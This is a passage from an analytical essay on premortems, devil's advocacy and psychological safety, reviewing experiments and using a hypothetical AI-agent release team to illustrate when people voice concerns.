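*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that assigning someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit of dissent, even when that person believed the criticism. The study used a management problem to compare authentic dissent with three versions of the role. In one version nobody knew the advocate's real opinion, in another everybody knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, and in the third everybody knew that the advocate agreed with it. Only authentic dissent led people to come up with more solutions,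 and more creative ones.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to a colleague who is playing a part. Arguing back has little point, because the colleague cannot be persuaded to change position, and the role takes away the courage that makes a sincere objection hard to ignore. Other researchers reported a similar result in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), which describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement protected groups better than devil's advocacy did against looking only for supporting information.

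Both of Nemeth's experiments used scripted dissent and measured its effect on listeners, so they can't show whether inviting criticism would bring out a doubt that someone had been hiding. However valuable authentic dissent would be, a meeting has none if the evaluation engineer says nothing. Without an assigned critic, the team may hear no criticism.

### Which kind of dissent a premortem produces

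A premortem has features of both. The leader assigns everyone to find fault, but nobody tells them what to say. An evaluation engineer can write "the test tasks leaked into the training data" and believe it, while another member writes something far-fetched just to fill the page.

In Nemeth's work, the closest match to a premortem member is the advocate whom everyone knew to believe the assigned position, and that advocate did no better than the other advocates. On that evidence, a premortem would produce pretend dissent even when people speak sincerely. But the match is imperfect, because Nemeth's advocate argued an assigned position alone against a united majority, whereas premortem members choose their own criticisms and hear criticisms from everyone else. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview about this research,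 attributes a majority's power to its unanimity, which even a mistaken challenger can break. A premortem in which six people each read out a reason for failure would therefore break it thoroughly.

But the pretence that makes it safer to speak may also make a warning easier to dismiss. The engineer can raise the leak in a premortem because it sounds like an answer to a puzzle, and the product lead can treat it as part of the game for the same reason. If colleagues can't tell whether a warning is sincere or was invented for the exercise, they have little reason to rethink a launch they already favour.

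A leader could reduce this problem by ending the pretence before the team chooses remedies and asking members which of these things they actually believe. Teams at Savannah River do something similar when members use sticky notes to mark the risks that worry them most. The engineer would then have to openly endorse the warning in front of the product lead, unless members marked the risks privately, as they do in the nominal group technique.

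### Sparing the critic

Advocates of the premortem have a good reason to reject devil's advocacy as a substitute. A devil's advocate is one person attacking colleagues' work while they defend it, and some of the resentment may outlast the meeting. In a premortem the whole group criticises the plan, so no one becomes what Kahneman calls the enemy.

Waddell and colleagues found personal conflict, which supports the first half of this reply. The evidence is much weaker for the second half, that sharing the job among everyone avoids the conflict. Greitemeyer and colleagues rotated the roles among group members, but they measured what the groups discussed and decided, not how well the members got on.

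A more recent experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), gave the role to a language model. It put 48 people in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. Every group made decisions both with and without the model supplying counterarguments. With the model, the atmosphere was more flexible, and members were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome. This would fit the idea that people resent a human critic more than the criticism. But the experiment compared the model with having no such critic, not with a human devil's advocate. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of a good decision, since the Dutch board members were satisfied even though most of their groups chose the wrong candidate.

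Even if the reply is right about devil's advocacy, it doesn't refute the rest of the rival view. In a nominal group session the whole team can criticise the plan, and in a Delphi survey the criticism is anonymous. A product lead could spare the evaluation engineer the role of lone critic just as well by asking all six people to write down the release's worst weaknesses as by announcing that the agent had failed.

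## The view that people stay silent because speaking is costly

Suppose the evaluation engineer has thought about speaking and decided against it. The suspicion about the test data may be wrong. Even if it is right, the launch date is public, so the product lead will probably go ahead anyway, and the product lead also writes the engineer's annual review. A better question or more time to write would not remove these reasons for staying silent. Researchers who study psychological safety think much of the silence at work occurs because people expect speaking up to hurt them and achieve little. Those people may well be right. On this view, a premortem is unlikely to change their expectations, because everyone knows it is one unusual hour in a working relationship that lasts for years.

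### A sum the engineer might do

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, the study on which most later researchers build, describes two kinds of cost. People who admit an error or ask for help may look incompetent. They may also make a bad impression on whoever decides promotions, raises and project assignments. Edmondson suggests that team members will reveal an error if they believe that nobody will reject them for it and that the team can put the information to use. Both conditions fit into a simple inequality. A person speaks if

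p × B > q × L,

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is how much the change is worth to the speaker, q is the chance of a penalty and L is how much the penalty would hurt.

The company gets most of the benefit of a good warning, but any penalty for speaking up falls entirely on the speaker. An engineer whose warning saves the company from a lawsuit gains a clear conscience and perhaps some credit, though it is hard to get credit for preventing a failure. If the warning delays the launch for nothing, everybody knows to blame the engineer. Staying silent can therefore be sensible for the engineer even when it is very bad for the company.

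The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what a premortem could and couldn't change. It measures benefits and penalties in arbitrary points, based on how much each outcome matters to the engineer.

| Situation | Chance of changing the decision × benefit | Chance of a penalty × its size | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 10% × 30 = 3 | 25% × 20 = 5 | stays silent |
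| Premortem | 10% × 30 = 3 | 10% × 20 = 2 | speaks |
| Premortem when the decision is all but final | 5% × 30 = 1.5 | 10% × 20 = 2 | stays silent |
| Premortem when the engineer's contract is up for renewal | 10% × 30 = 3 | 10% × 60 = 6 | stays silent |

A premortem mainly lowers the chance of being penalized for raising a concern, because everyone is finding fault and no one stands out. That is enough for someone who was already close to speaking. It does little to reduce the severity of the penalty, which in an AI company may depend on reporting channels, contracts and protection against retaliation. The product lead can also still ignore the concerns people raise.

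Even the lower chance of a penalty depends on trust. According to the McKinsey Quarterly article that describes the aviation project, people often hold back to protect their own interests even when a project leader asks for honest critiques. The article also asserts that "the very structure of a premortem makes it safe" to identify problems, but it offers no measurement of that safety. The structure can't stop a product lead from remembering what someone said months earlier.

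Klein could answer that the inequality leaves out the credit people gain in a premortem for naming a good cause of failure. If that credit were large enough, the engineer would speak in every row of the table. But the engineer can earn the same credit with a harmless answer, such as "a customer sets the refund limit too high", so the credit is a reason to speak but not a reason to choose a dangerous answer over a safe one.

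Some evidence suggests that people do choose the comfortable reasons. In a series of studies, Gandhi found that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. Those participants may have sincerely believed what they wrote, so the result doesn't show that they were afraid to blame themselves. It does show that a team can fill a whiteboard with reasons without anyone mentioning their own mistakes, such as the evaluation team's part in the suspected leak.

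### Rules that nobody states

Few people make a calculation like this in a meeting. Edmondson thinks they act on tacit beliefs about "the way things are around here", which are so automatic that nobody examines them. In her earlier study of hospital teams, nurses in the same hospital held opposite beliefs about reporting a drug error. One explained that because the drugs were toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!" The errors were equally dangerous on both teams, but nurses on some teams kept them to themselves.

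In interviews at a manufacturing company, she found similar rules. On one management team, people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before they said what they thought. Members of a product development team had doubts about a project that seemed to serve the company's internal needs rather than its customers. A colleague recalled that some of the others just wanted to carry out the assignment without questioning it, because they were "worried about getting their hands slapped". In a 2011 paper, James Detert and Edmondson called such beliefs taken-for-granted rules of self-censorship. The evaluation engineer seems to follow one such rule, that you shouldn't raise a suspicion you can't prove.

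People might find it easier to suspend an unexamined rule about staying silent than a deliberate calculation of the risks. When Klein asked his class whether anyone had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up at once, without months of trust-building. But a conference audience risks little by criticising an agenda. A nurse who has watched a colleague "put on trial" has evidence that speaking up is dangerous, and still has it when the same manager asks a new question.

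People also differ in how much danger they see. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, cite research by Detert and Ethan Burris on voice, which means speaking up at work about problems or ideas, usually to someone with more power. In that research, employees with a more proactive personality felt safer than others, even after the researchers controlled for leaders' behavior and employees' satisfaction. The security specialist and the evaluation engineer may therefore judge the same invitation from the product lead differently.

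### Measuring a shared belief

Edmondson defined psychological safety as a belief that members of a team share, so she had to show that it varied by team and not just with how bold or timid each person was. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at the manufacturing company. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Agreeing with the second statement lowered the safety score. Differences between teams accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in people's scores, which is a large share given that everyone worked under the same company policies.

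She also asked how often each team sought feedback, shared information, asked for help, discussed errors and tried things out, which she called learning behaviour. Teams with more psychological safety did much more of it. The correlation was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When managers who received the teams' work rated the learning behaviour, the correlation was 0.60, which is still high and harder to explain by cheerful team members rating everything favourably.

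One of Edmondson's results complicates the inequality. She expected learning to depend also on team efficacy, the belief that the team can do its job, but efficacy no longer helped to explain how much a team learned once she took psychological safety into account. This does not necessarily mean that people worry about the penalty and hardly at all about whether speaking will be useful, because the efficacy questions were about whether the team could do anything it set out to accomplish. The evaluation engineer may have complete faith in the team's abilities and still expect the product lead to launch on time despite any concerns raised.

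Edmondson says that a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. Psychological safety may lead people to discuss errors, or people who have discussed errors without coming to harm may feel safe afterwards. A good leader could also produce both. She thinks the influence probably runs in both directions, and her case studies suggest that it can trap a team. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a publications team scored 3.9 on psychological safety, while two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the publications team said its leader did not want to know when things were going badly. People on such teams withheld what they thought because of private worries about the team, so nobody could find out whether the worries were justified. Edmondson concluded that these teams were unlikely to escape this pattern without outside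 help.

### What the later studies add

Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After they adjusted for measurement error, psychological safety correlated with learning behaviour at 0.62 among individuals and 0.52 among groups, and with information sharing at 0.52 and 0.50. They did not analyse speaking up as a separate outcome, so these are the closest figures they give for its link to psychological safety.

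The figures are probably too high, because the same people typically reported both how safe they felt and how well everything else was going. Only 13 per cent of the correlations came from studies that used different sources for the two. Correlations were 27 per cent higher when researchers collected everything from the same people at the same time than when they used different sources at different times. The difference was largest for leadership, which this view emphasises. Among groups, the correlation between safety and good relations with the leader was 0.44 when one source rated both, and 0.15 when different sources did. Frazier and colleagues add that separate sources may understate the link, since a leader's behaviour affects people only as they perceive it.

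Performance showed a similar pattern. Individuals who felt safer got better subjective ratings, such as those from supervisors (0.40), but hardly did better on objective measures such as course results (0.07). The gap shows how much subjective and objective measures can differ, though it doesn't show that safety fails to make people speak. Almost all the evidence in this field is subjective. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covers 217 studies, all of which measured safety through people's own reports rather than by observing behaviour.

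Surveys of how safe people feel have a serious gap for anyone interested in withheld concerns. When a team's members report feeling safe, the survey can't show whether they voice their doubts or nobody has had a doubt worth the risk of voicing.

Fear also doesn't explain every silence. Someone may not mention a fact because they don't think of it as a concern, and the inequality doesn't cover that case. A team whose members feel safer might still chat more and so come across unshared information such as the persistent logins.

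### An experiment with managers

The best evidence that leaders can change psychological safety is a randomised trial at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) summarises the current version of the study. The full account is a chapter of Castro's doctoral thesis, *Managing Culture* (published as Fernández Castro, 2025).

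In September 2021 the company's leadership e-mailed two randomly chosen groups of team managers, encouraging them to build psychological safety through regular one-to-one meetings with each team member. One group received a page of advice about people's individual needs, such as asking each person to bring a topic that mattered to them. The other group received a page about tasks, which advised finding out what stood in the way of people's best work, such as competing goals or faulty technology, and removing it. A control group learned only that the company was studying meeting habits. The company sent reminders for six weeks, which managers were free to ignore.

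The researchers measured psychological safety by averaging employees' agreement with two survey statements, one about feeling safe giving colleagues feedback and the other about whether the team values differing views. The control group started at about 83 points out of 100. The needs advice raised psychological safety by 1.7 points compared with the control group, or 14 per cent of a standard deviation. The tasks advice raised it by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

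The needs advice produced a much larger gain, 4.9 points, among the third of teams that began with the lowest scores and so had more room to improve. It also worked better for junior managers (3.1 points, against 0.2 for senior ones) and for teams with a below-average share of women (2.7 against 0.5). The tasks advice helped only the middle third of teams by starting score, adding 2.9 points. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because they designed the trial to measure the overall effect.

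Earlier descriptions of the trial give a larger sample than the 544 teams and 4,349 employees analysed in the current (2025) version. The version that Castro and colleagues circulated in November 2022 gives over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, which covers roughly all the office-based teams in the division. In the 2025 version, they count as randomised only the 684 teams that had both company records and at least five responses to the survey before the trial. About a fifth of those teams then dropped out because they lacked a usable survey afterwards, and the loss was nearly the same in all three groups. The main result has hardly changed, because even in 2022 the researchers could compare before and after for only 508 to 517 teams.

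Calendar data from 144 teams show that managers who received the needs advice held about 28 per cent more one-to-one meetings, so the e-mails changed managers' behaviour. Nobody recorded whether employees disclosed anything in those meetings or in later team meetings. The summary of *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, a practitioner article on the research, credits the advice with increasing "speaking-up behaviors", which the trial did not measure.

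The survey statement closest to the engineer's problem was "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". It appeared in a separate survey about the whole organisation, and the needs advice moved the answers by only 0.1 points. The estimate is too rough to rule out a gain as large as the one within teams, and six weeks of better meetings with one manager might not change anyone's view of an entire company. Still, the statements that improved were about colleagues and perspectives, not fear of consequences.

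Employees who received more attention may also have rated everything more favorably. Ratings of the manager as supportive rose by 1.6 points and as a role model by 2.0, about as much as ratings of psychological safety. Better views of the manager could be what increases psychological safety, as the researchers think, or general goodwill could have raised all the ratings.

Another experiment in the same thesis did measure what people do, though it concerned helping colleagues, not criticising plans. A Ugandan bank gave public awards to its most supportive employees in half of 78 branches. Two months later, the researchers invited staff to contribute their expertise, and told some that this would stay private, some that colleagues would know and some that top management would know. When it was private, 44 per cent volunteered in branches with the award and 43 per cent in the others. The award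 increased volunteering by 15 per cent when colleagues would know and by 30 per cent when management would. Fernández Castro concludes that the award worked through reputation and career concerns. If employees consider what their managers will think before helping, they very likely do so before saying something unwelcome, and knowing that management would hear it would then keep them quiet.

### Premortems in safe and unsafe teams

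No published study seems to have measured psychological safety before and after a premortem, or compared how premortems work in teams with low and high safety. *The premortem* describes the nearest experiment, which put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams. Those who ran a premortem found more plausible and original risks than those who brainstormed. Gallop and Bischoff, who ran the experiment, think the method overcame "deliberate ignorance". But they counted risks and changes to the plan, and the teams worked on a scenario based on a historical case, so participants had no real launch or boss to worry about.

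The missing study would be worth running because the two views predict different results. If Klein is right that imagining a failure frees people to speak, a premortem should help most in the teams where speaking up feels least safe, because people there are holding back the most. The inequality predicts that it will help most in moderately safe teams. Members of very safe teams would have spoken anyway, and members of very unsafe ones will stay silent even when a premortem halves the risk of speaking.

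The Sandoz trial is very weak evidence for the second prediction. The tasks advice, which had managers ask what was getting in the way, resembles a premortem more than the needs advice does, and it helped only the teams in the middle. But the comparison is loose. The trial involved private conversations about a person's work, the outcome was a survey score, and the result for the least safe teams was too imprecise to rule out a gain of more than four points.

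Researchers could test this by adding a safety survey, given before the session and again a month later, to a trial of Klein's prediction. The trial would compare sessions that start by declaring the project a failure with sessions that start by sincerely asking what could go wrong. Researchers would count how many privately confided worries members raised in each. Writing a worry down for a stranger might make people more willing to voice it, but it would do so equally in both kinds of session.

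### What people learn from the first attempt

Defenders of the premortem can accept nearly everything in this view and still recommend the exercise. If safety comes from experience, people need a first experience of speaking without being punished, and an hour in which everyone has to criticise the plan is an easy way to provide one. Edmondson's account supports them, since she expects people to come to feel safer when they take a risk and the team doesn't punish them. Waiting is no substitute, because time spent together does not build safety by itself, according to *Years together don't make speaking up easier* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). Teams that feel safe, however long they have existed, share certain habits, such as inviting different opinions.

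Psychological safety also seems less fixed than the word "culture" suggests. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers six weeks apart correlated at only 0.27, and managers at Sandoz shifted their teams' scores in about the same time. Scores could presumably fall as quickly as they rose.

Suppose the engineer believes there is a one-in-five chance that the product lead is a good listener, who acts on 40 per cent of serious warnings, and that otherwise the product lead acts on only 2.5 per cent. This gives the 10 per cent chance of being heard in the table above. The engineer then raises a serious concern in a premortem, and the product lead acts on it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the engineer should now put the chance of being heard next time at about 33 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, that is enough to make the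 engineer speak even in an ordinary meeting. The danger is that the exercise teaches the opposite lesson if the product lead ignores the concern.

If the product lead does nothing, the chance falls to 7.5 per cent, and the engineer will still speak up in the next premortem. If nothing happens after that one either, the chance falls to 5.7 per cent and the engineer stops speaking up even in premortems. The other four people at the table saw the same thing and can draw the same conclusion without risking anything themselves.

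On these numbers, a sceptical team gains more from one visible response than it loses from one disappointment, which favours trying. But the team has to respond to a concern that mattered. Kahneman guesses that a plan will usually survive a premortem with a few improvements. A member whose point led to one of them learns that speaking up works. That lesson is lost on a member who thought the release should wait and saw the team add a line to the user manual instead, and who learns that speaking up is ineffective.

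On this view, the last step of the premortem is unusually important, because when somebody brings the list back, the team finds out what happened to the concerns people were brave enough to write down.

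## Whether assuming failure yields more and better reasons

A premortem might still help a team whose members are hiding nothing, if assuming failure helps them think of causes they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this part of Klein's argument more than any other, probably because it is the easiest to test. An experimenter only needs to ask people to explain something and vary how the question is worded.

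### Certain events and possible ones

In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published the experiment that Klein cites. They asked some people to explain an event that might happen, and others to explain an event as if it were certain to happen. According to *The premortem*, the people who treated the event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons. At that rate, someone who can think of ten reasons why a product might fail would think of about thirteen after hearing that it had failed.

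Mitchell and colleagues attributed the extra reasons people find through "prospective hindsight" to certainty about the event, not to its place in time, although the term suggests that looking back from the future is what helps. People who look back on an event are usually also sure that it happened, so the researchers varied certainty and timing separately. This is possible because people can be certain about a future event, such as tomorrow's sunrise, and unsure about a past one, such as whether a cousin passed last week's exam.

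Caruso, Maglio and Van Boven (2025) point out that the past is less controllable than the future as well as more certain, and argue that people overgeneralise such differences when they picture events. A premortem may therefore make the imagined failure feel both certain and beyond control. Certainty seems to help people find causes, but feeling that it is too late to act would be unhelpful in an exercise meant to prevent the failure.

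If the gain comes from certainty, the product lead's prompt "This release will fail. Why?" should work about as well as "It is six months from now, and the release has failed." The result is also some evidence against the view that any structured criticism works as well, because the researchers asked both groups for reasons and changed only how certain the event was. But three extra reasons on a list of ten is a modest gain. In the earliest brainstorming experiment, having people work alone nearly doubled the number of ideas.

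### How "more reasons" became "correct reasons"

In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons but did not assess their quality, as *The premortem* points out. Even an implausible reason would have added to the count. They did not measure correctness, and could hardly have done so, because an imagined event has no real causes to compare the reasons with.

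Klein's version has spread further than the original, including into advice for people who build AI. Mathewson (2019), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning*, recommends a premortem to developers and repeats Klein's sentence almost word for word, including "correctly", but cites only the 1989 paper, which has no measure of correctness. Mathewson and Pilarski (2022), in *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, written when both worked at DeepMind, drop the word and cite Klein as well as the 1989 paper. They still write that the ability to identify "the reasons for future outcomes" can rise by 30 per cent, which sounds as if the extra reasons were the true ones.

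Other sources depart further from the original finding. A management textbook hosted by the City University of New York credits the 30 per cent to "the simple exercise of imagining what could go wrong", which is closer to the question that produced fewer reasons in 1989. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a paper about using AI to help people think through the purpose of their meetings, states that premortems "have been shown to improve collaborative outcomes", a broader claim than most of the experiments could support.

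Some guides do describe the figure correctly. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), part of a library of instructions for AI agents, explains that the figure refers to the number of reasons, not to better decisions. It adds that there is no strong evidence that premortems lead to fewer failed projects.

The difference matters to a developer with limited resources for safety. Suppose the release team has a spare afternoon and could either run a premortem or rerun the safety tests with the agent logged in. If the premortem made people 30 per cent better at finding the true causes of failure, it would be a strong candidate. If it gave them three more possible reasons for failure, it might still be worth the time, but someone would need to check whether those reasons were any good.

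### Scoring the risks against a real project

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came much closer to testing Klein's claim. They randomly assigned 101 programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then received the same plan for adding a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that until then had exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

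A panel of senior faculty members then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality risks." *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and that their changes to the plan were also better.

The scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The original project had missed certain rare and potentially catastrophic risks, which the researchers call black swans, and the premortem teams were better at finding them. This is the best evidence that assuming failure helps people find real causes, so it is odd that guides still cite the 1989 study for that claim.

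The experiment has an important weakness, though. If the teams followed the usual form of each technique, only the premortem teams wrote down their ideas alone before discussing them, which would have given them an advantage even without the assumption of failure. The nominal group technique would have been a fairer comparison because its participants also write alone first.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 101 people worked in between 17 and 25 teams, or about ten for each technique. All the teams worked on the same torpedo. Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the premortem as superior to brainstorming "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

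The scoring also favours risks that seem creative. In the release example, "the agent stays logged in between tasks" is a dull technical fact that the infrastructure engineer has known for months. A panel would probably find it plausible but might well give it a low mark for creativity, in which case it would not count as a quality risk. Rewarding creativity is reasonable when a team is trying to anticipate unprecedented risks, but much of what goes unsaid in teams is ordinary, and this measure could miss it.

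### Cadets on an obstacle course

Most of these experiments end when people hand in their lists, but in one, the participants went on to carry out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016), a set of presentation slides from Michigan Technological University, describes small teams of student officers who faced six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half, so the researchers could compare the two methods within each team.

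With the premortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors. They were also less likely to fixate on an approach that was not working, and they took no longer on the course overall. The slides list 48 cadets, but a master's thesis finished at the same university the next year lists 52. The thesis also reports fewer fouls, less fixation and no change in planning or execution time.

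This is encouraging because it concerns fouls that actually happened rather than risks that someone listed. However, the experiment compared a premortem with standard military practice, so the cadets may have done better simply because they spent their planning time looking harder for faults. The experiment doesn't show that they needed to imagine failure to do that.

Two further experiments in the thesis compared the premortem with an exercise in which people describe the worst case. Both exercises direct attention to disaster, but only the premortem treats the disaster as having happened. In the first experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, some alone and some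 in groups, and those who did the premortem came up with more reasons. Groups also found more solutions than individuals.

The first result could be due to chance. If 36 people used each method, the experiment had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Familiarity with the plan could also plausibly explain why the two results differ. People who know a plan well already have worries about it, and any question about trouble may be enough to get them to write those down. People who are new to a plan have to invent their reasons, and may need more help from the question. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, a release team that has spent a year building its agent should expect to gain less from assuming failure than an outsider would.

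In both comparisons, people also gave different kinds of reasons under the two methods, and in the first they proposed different kinds of solutions. A team with time for two exercises might therefore learn more by running one of each than by running the premortem twice.

### Why confidence falls

The other common measure is plan confidence, a person's rating of how likely a plan is to succeed. In the conference paper *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) divided 178 university students between five conditions and gave them a plan for locking down in response to H1N1 flu. The premortem's effect on confidence was about twice that of either listing drawbacks or listing pros and cons.

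This is the strongest evidence against the rival view, because a student who lists only cons is doing roughly what its proponents recommend. Veinott and colleagues attribute the result to assuming that failure has occurred and focusing on the reasons for it. Klein was one of the researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable. The paper has also not been widely read. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, published five years later, reports finding no empirical evidence on the premortem as a remedy for overconfidence.

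A second, less often mentioned result of the study is that the students' confidence rose again when they proposed solutions, and it rose most in the premortem condition. That makes sense if the solutions were good, but nobody tested whether they were. It could also mean that people who have scared themselves are easily reassured by their own ideas. In the release meeting, the team might stop worrying once someone suggested adding a warning to the user manual.

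In *Premortem*, a 2020 poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared imagining failure with imagining success. They asked 53 students to suppose that their university had reported a possible security breach and given them five days to change their e-mail password. The students rated their confidence in a plan from 0 to 100, then imagined that the plan had completely failed or completely succeeded, or did an unrelated task, and rated it again. Confidence fell further among the students who imagined failure than among the others, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. Only the students who imagined failure differed from those who did the unrelated task.

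In a second experiment, with 43 students, people who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as people who did it in groups. The F statistic (0.85) and p-value (0.772) printed for this comparison don't match, but an F of 0.085 would fit the p-value, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. The difference isn't significant either way. Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more confidence, which would make sense if a premortem works by letting people hear their colleagues' doubts. The test was weak, since a sample of 43 can reveal only a large difference and few students would have been withholding doubts about a password. Still, the result suggests that a premortem can lower someone's confidence without any discussion.

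Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change in procedure "led to better idea generation". Their poster reports how confident people were and how well they thought they understood the plan, but not the number or quality of their ideas.

Explanation bias could also account for all of these drops in confidence. Psychologists have found many times that people who explain a hypothetical outcome come to think it more likely, even when an experimenter chose the outcome. A student who has just explained why a lockdown failed may give the lockdown a lower rating for that reason alone. If so, confidence would fall just as far in a good plan as in a bad one. Explanation bias should also make people more confident after they explain a success. Keysor and colleagues found no clear sign of that, but a group of about eighteen students is too small to rule it out.

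### When lower confidence is an improvement

Lower confidence is a gain only if the team was overrating the plan, and by enough. Let c be the team's confidence, p the plan's real chance of success and d the amount by which a premortem lowers confidence. The team ends up closer to the truth only if

c − p > d/2.

Suppose the release team is 90 per cent sure that its agent will work, and the premortem lowers this to 70 per cent. If the real chance is 60 per cent, the error shrinks from 30 points to 10. If the real chance is 85 per cent, the error grows from 5 points to 15. A 20-point drop makes the team's estimate more accurate only if the team had overrated the plan by more than 10 points.

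In the experiments with the lockdown and the password, nobody knew p, so the results can't show whether the students were too confident or not confident enough. Most teams are probably too confident, because people routinely underestimate how long projects will take and what they will cost. But a premortem's effect doesn't adjust to the plan, and a cautious team that had already allowed for trouble could easily become too pessimistic.

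The error matters most near the point where it would change the decision. A release is worth making, on average, if

p > L/(G + L),

where G is what the company gains from a success and L is what it loses from a failure. If a failure would cost four times as much as a success would earn, the company should release the agent only if its chance of working is above 80 per cent. A team whose confidence falls from 97 per cent to 87 will go ahead as before. A team whose confidence falls from 88 per cent to 78 will hold the release back, and if 88 was right, it will have given up a good product for nothing.

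People who use premortems in government have noticed this danger. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants may use the exercise to weaken a strategy, or drag it out in a futile attempt to remove every risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. An AI company could answer that it would rather delay ten good releases than make one disastrous one. That may be the right policy, but it belongs in the estimate of L, where people can see it and argue about it, because distorting p to get the same result hides the choice.

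One remedy is to imagine failure in both directions. In his course for ShadowBox Training, Klein teaches a "double-barreled" premortem that weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes? (2026)* uses a similar method to get language models to identify what a forecast depends on. The model is told to imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low, and to work backwards from each. The release team could likewise spend ten minutes on why the agent failed and another ten on why the company came to regret a delay. Since explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, explaining both should at least stop the exercise from pushing everyone the same way.

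### Blaming the customers

The largest test of premortems also gives their users the most reason to worry. Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people. Preregistering the studies meant recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. In the three main studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions for fantasy football and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Everyone except the people with health goals was paid according to how well they did.

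After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined that it had gone badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined a good outcome (the researchers call this a "preparade"), imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

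The drop in confidence and the extra blame on outside causes were clearest when people who imagined failure were compared with people who imagined success. Despite their lower confidence, the people who imagined failure were no more likely than anyone else to act to improve their results.

In the release example, this kind of blame could produce a list that looks thorough, which might include "criminals found a new way to trick the agent", "the customer gave it access to a public inbox" and "a payment company changed its software". All three could happen, and none is the team's fault, but the first two leave out internal causes. Criminals could trick the agent into sending them money because the infrastructure team had left it logged in, and nobody noticed beforehand because the evaluation team had wiped everything between tests. A team that lists only the external causes will probably respond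 by warning its customers, whereas listing the internal ones would lead it to change the login and rerun the tests.

Blaming outside causes for a failure can be correct. Predicting basketball results does depend on luck, and the people who imagined success may have been wrong to credit their own skill. The studies show that people explain imagined failures and successes differently, but they don't show which explanations are right. The timing of the imagined outcome may also matter. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* asked people to imagine succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and concluded that timing affects how stable the causes they name are, more than whether they blame the person or the situation.

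The lack of extra action is more troubling, because a premortem is supposed to change what people do. There may have been little worth doing about a basketball game, but people with health goals had plenty of options. But the participants all worked alone and online, and no one collected their reasons or asked them for a remedy. In a full premortem, the project manager goes through the list and changes the plan. Gandhi's results suggest that this step is essential, and that people who only imagine a failure shouldn't be expected to fix it unprompted. For each outside cause, a leader could also ask what the team did, or failed to do, that let it cause harm, though nobody seems to have tested whether that would help.

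Gandhi's studies and those of Keysor and colleagues are both known from research posters, which give less detail than a full paper. Gandhi's also appear to be the newest controlled tests of premortems on people. No replication of the lockdown or torpedo experiments seems to have come out between 2021 and 2026. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests a premortem, among other instructions, on language models. A language model doesn't face an annual review, so even a clear success there would be little evidence that a premortem would help the evaluation engineer.

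### Thirteen reasons instead of ten

Even if assuming failure reliably gave a team 30 per cent more reasons, the team might not be better off. Suppose it would normally list ten risks, two of them serious, and has time to deal with three. If it picked three at random, it would have a 53 per cent chance of including at least one serious risk. If a premortem added three more risks, none of them serious, that chance would fall to 42 per cent.

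| The list | Chance that three random picks include a serious risk |
|---|---|
| 10 risks, 2 of them serious | 53% |
| 13 risks, 2 of them serious | 42% |
| 13 risks, 3 of them serious | 58% |

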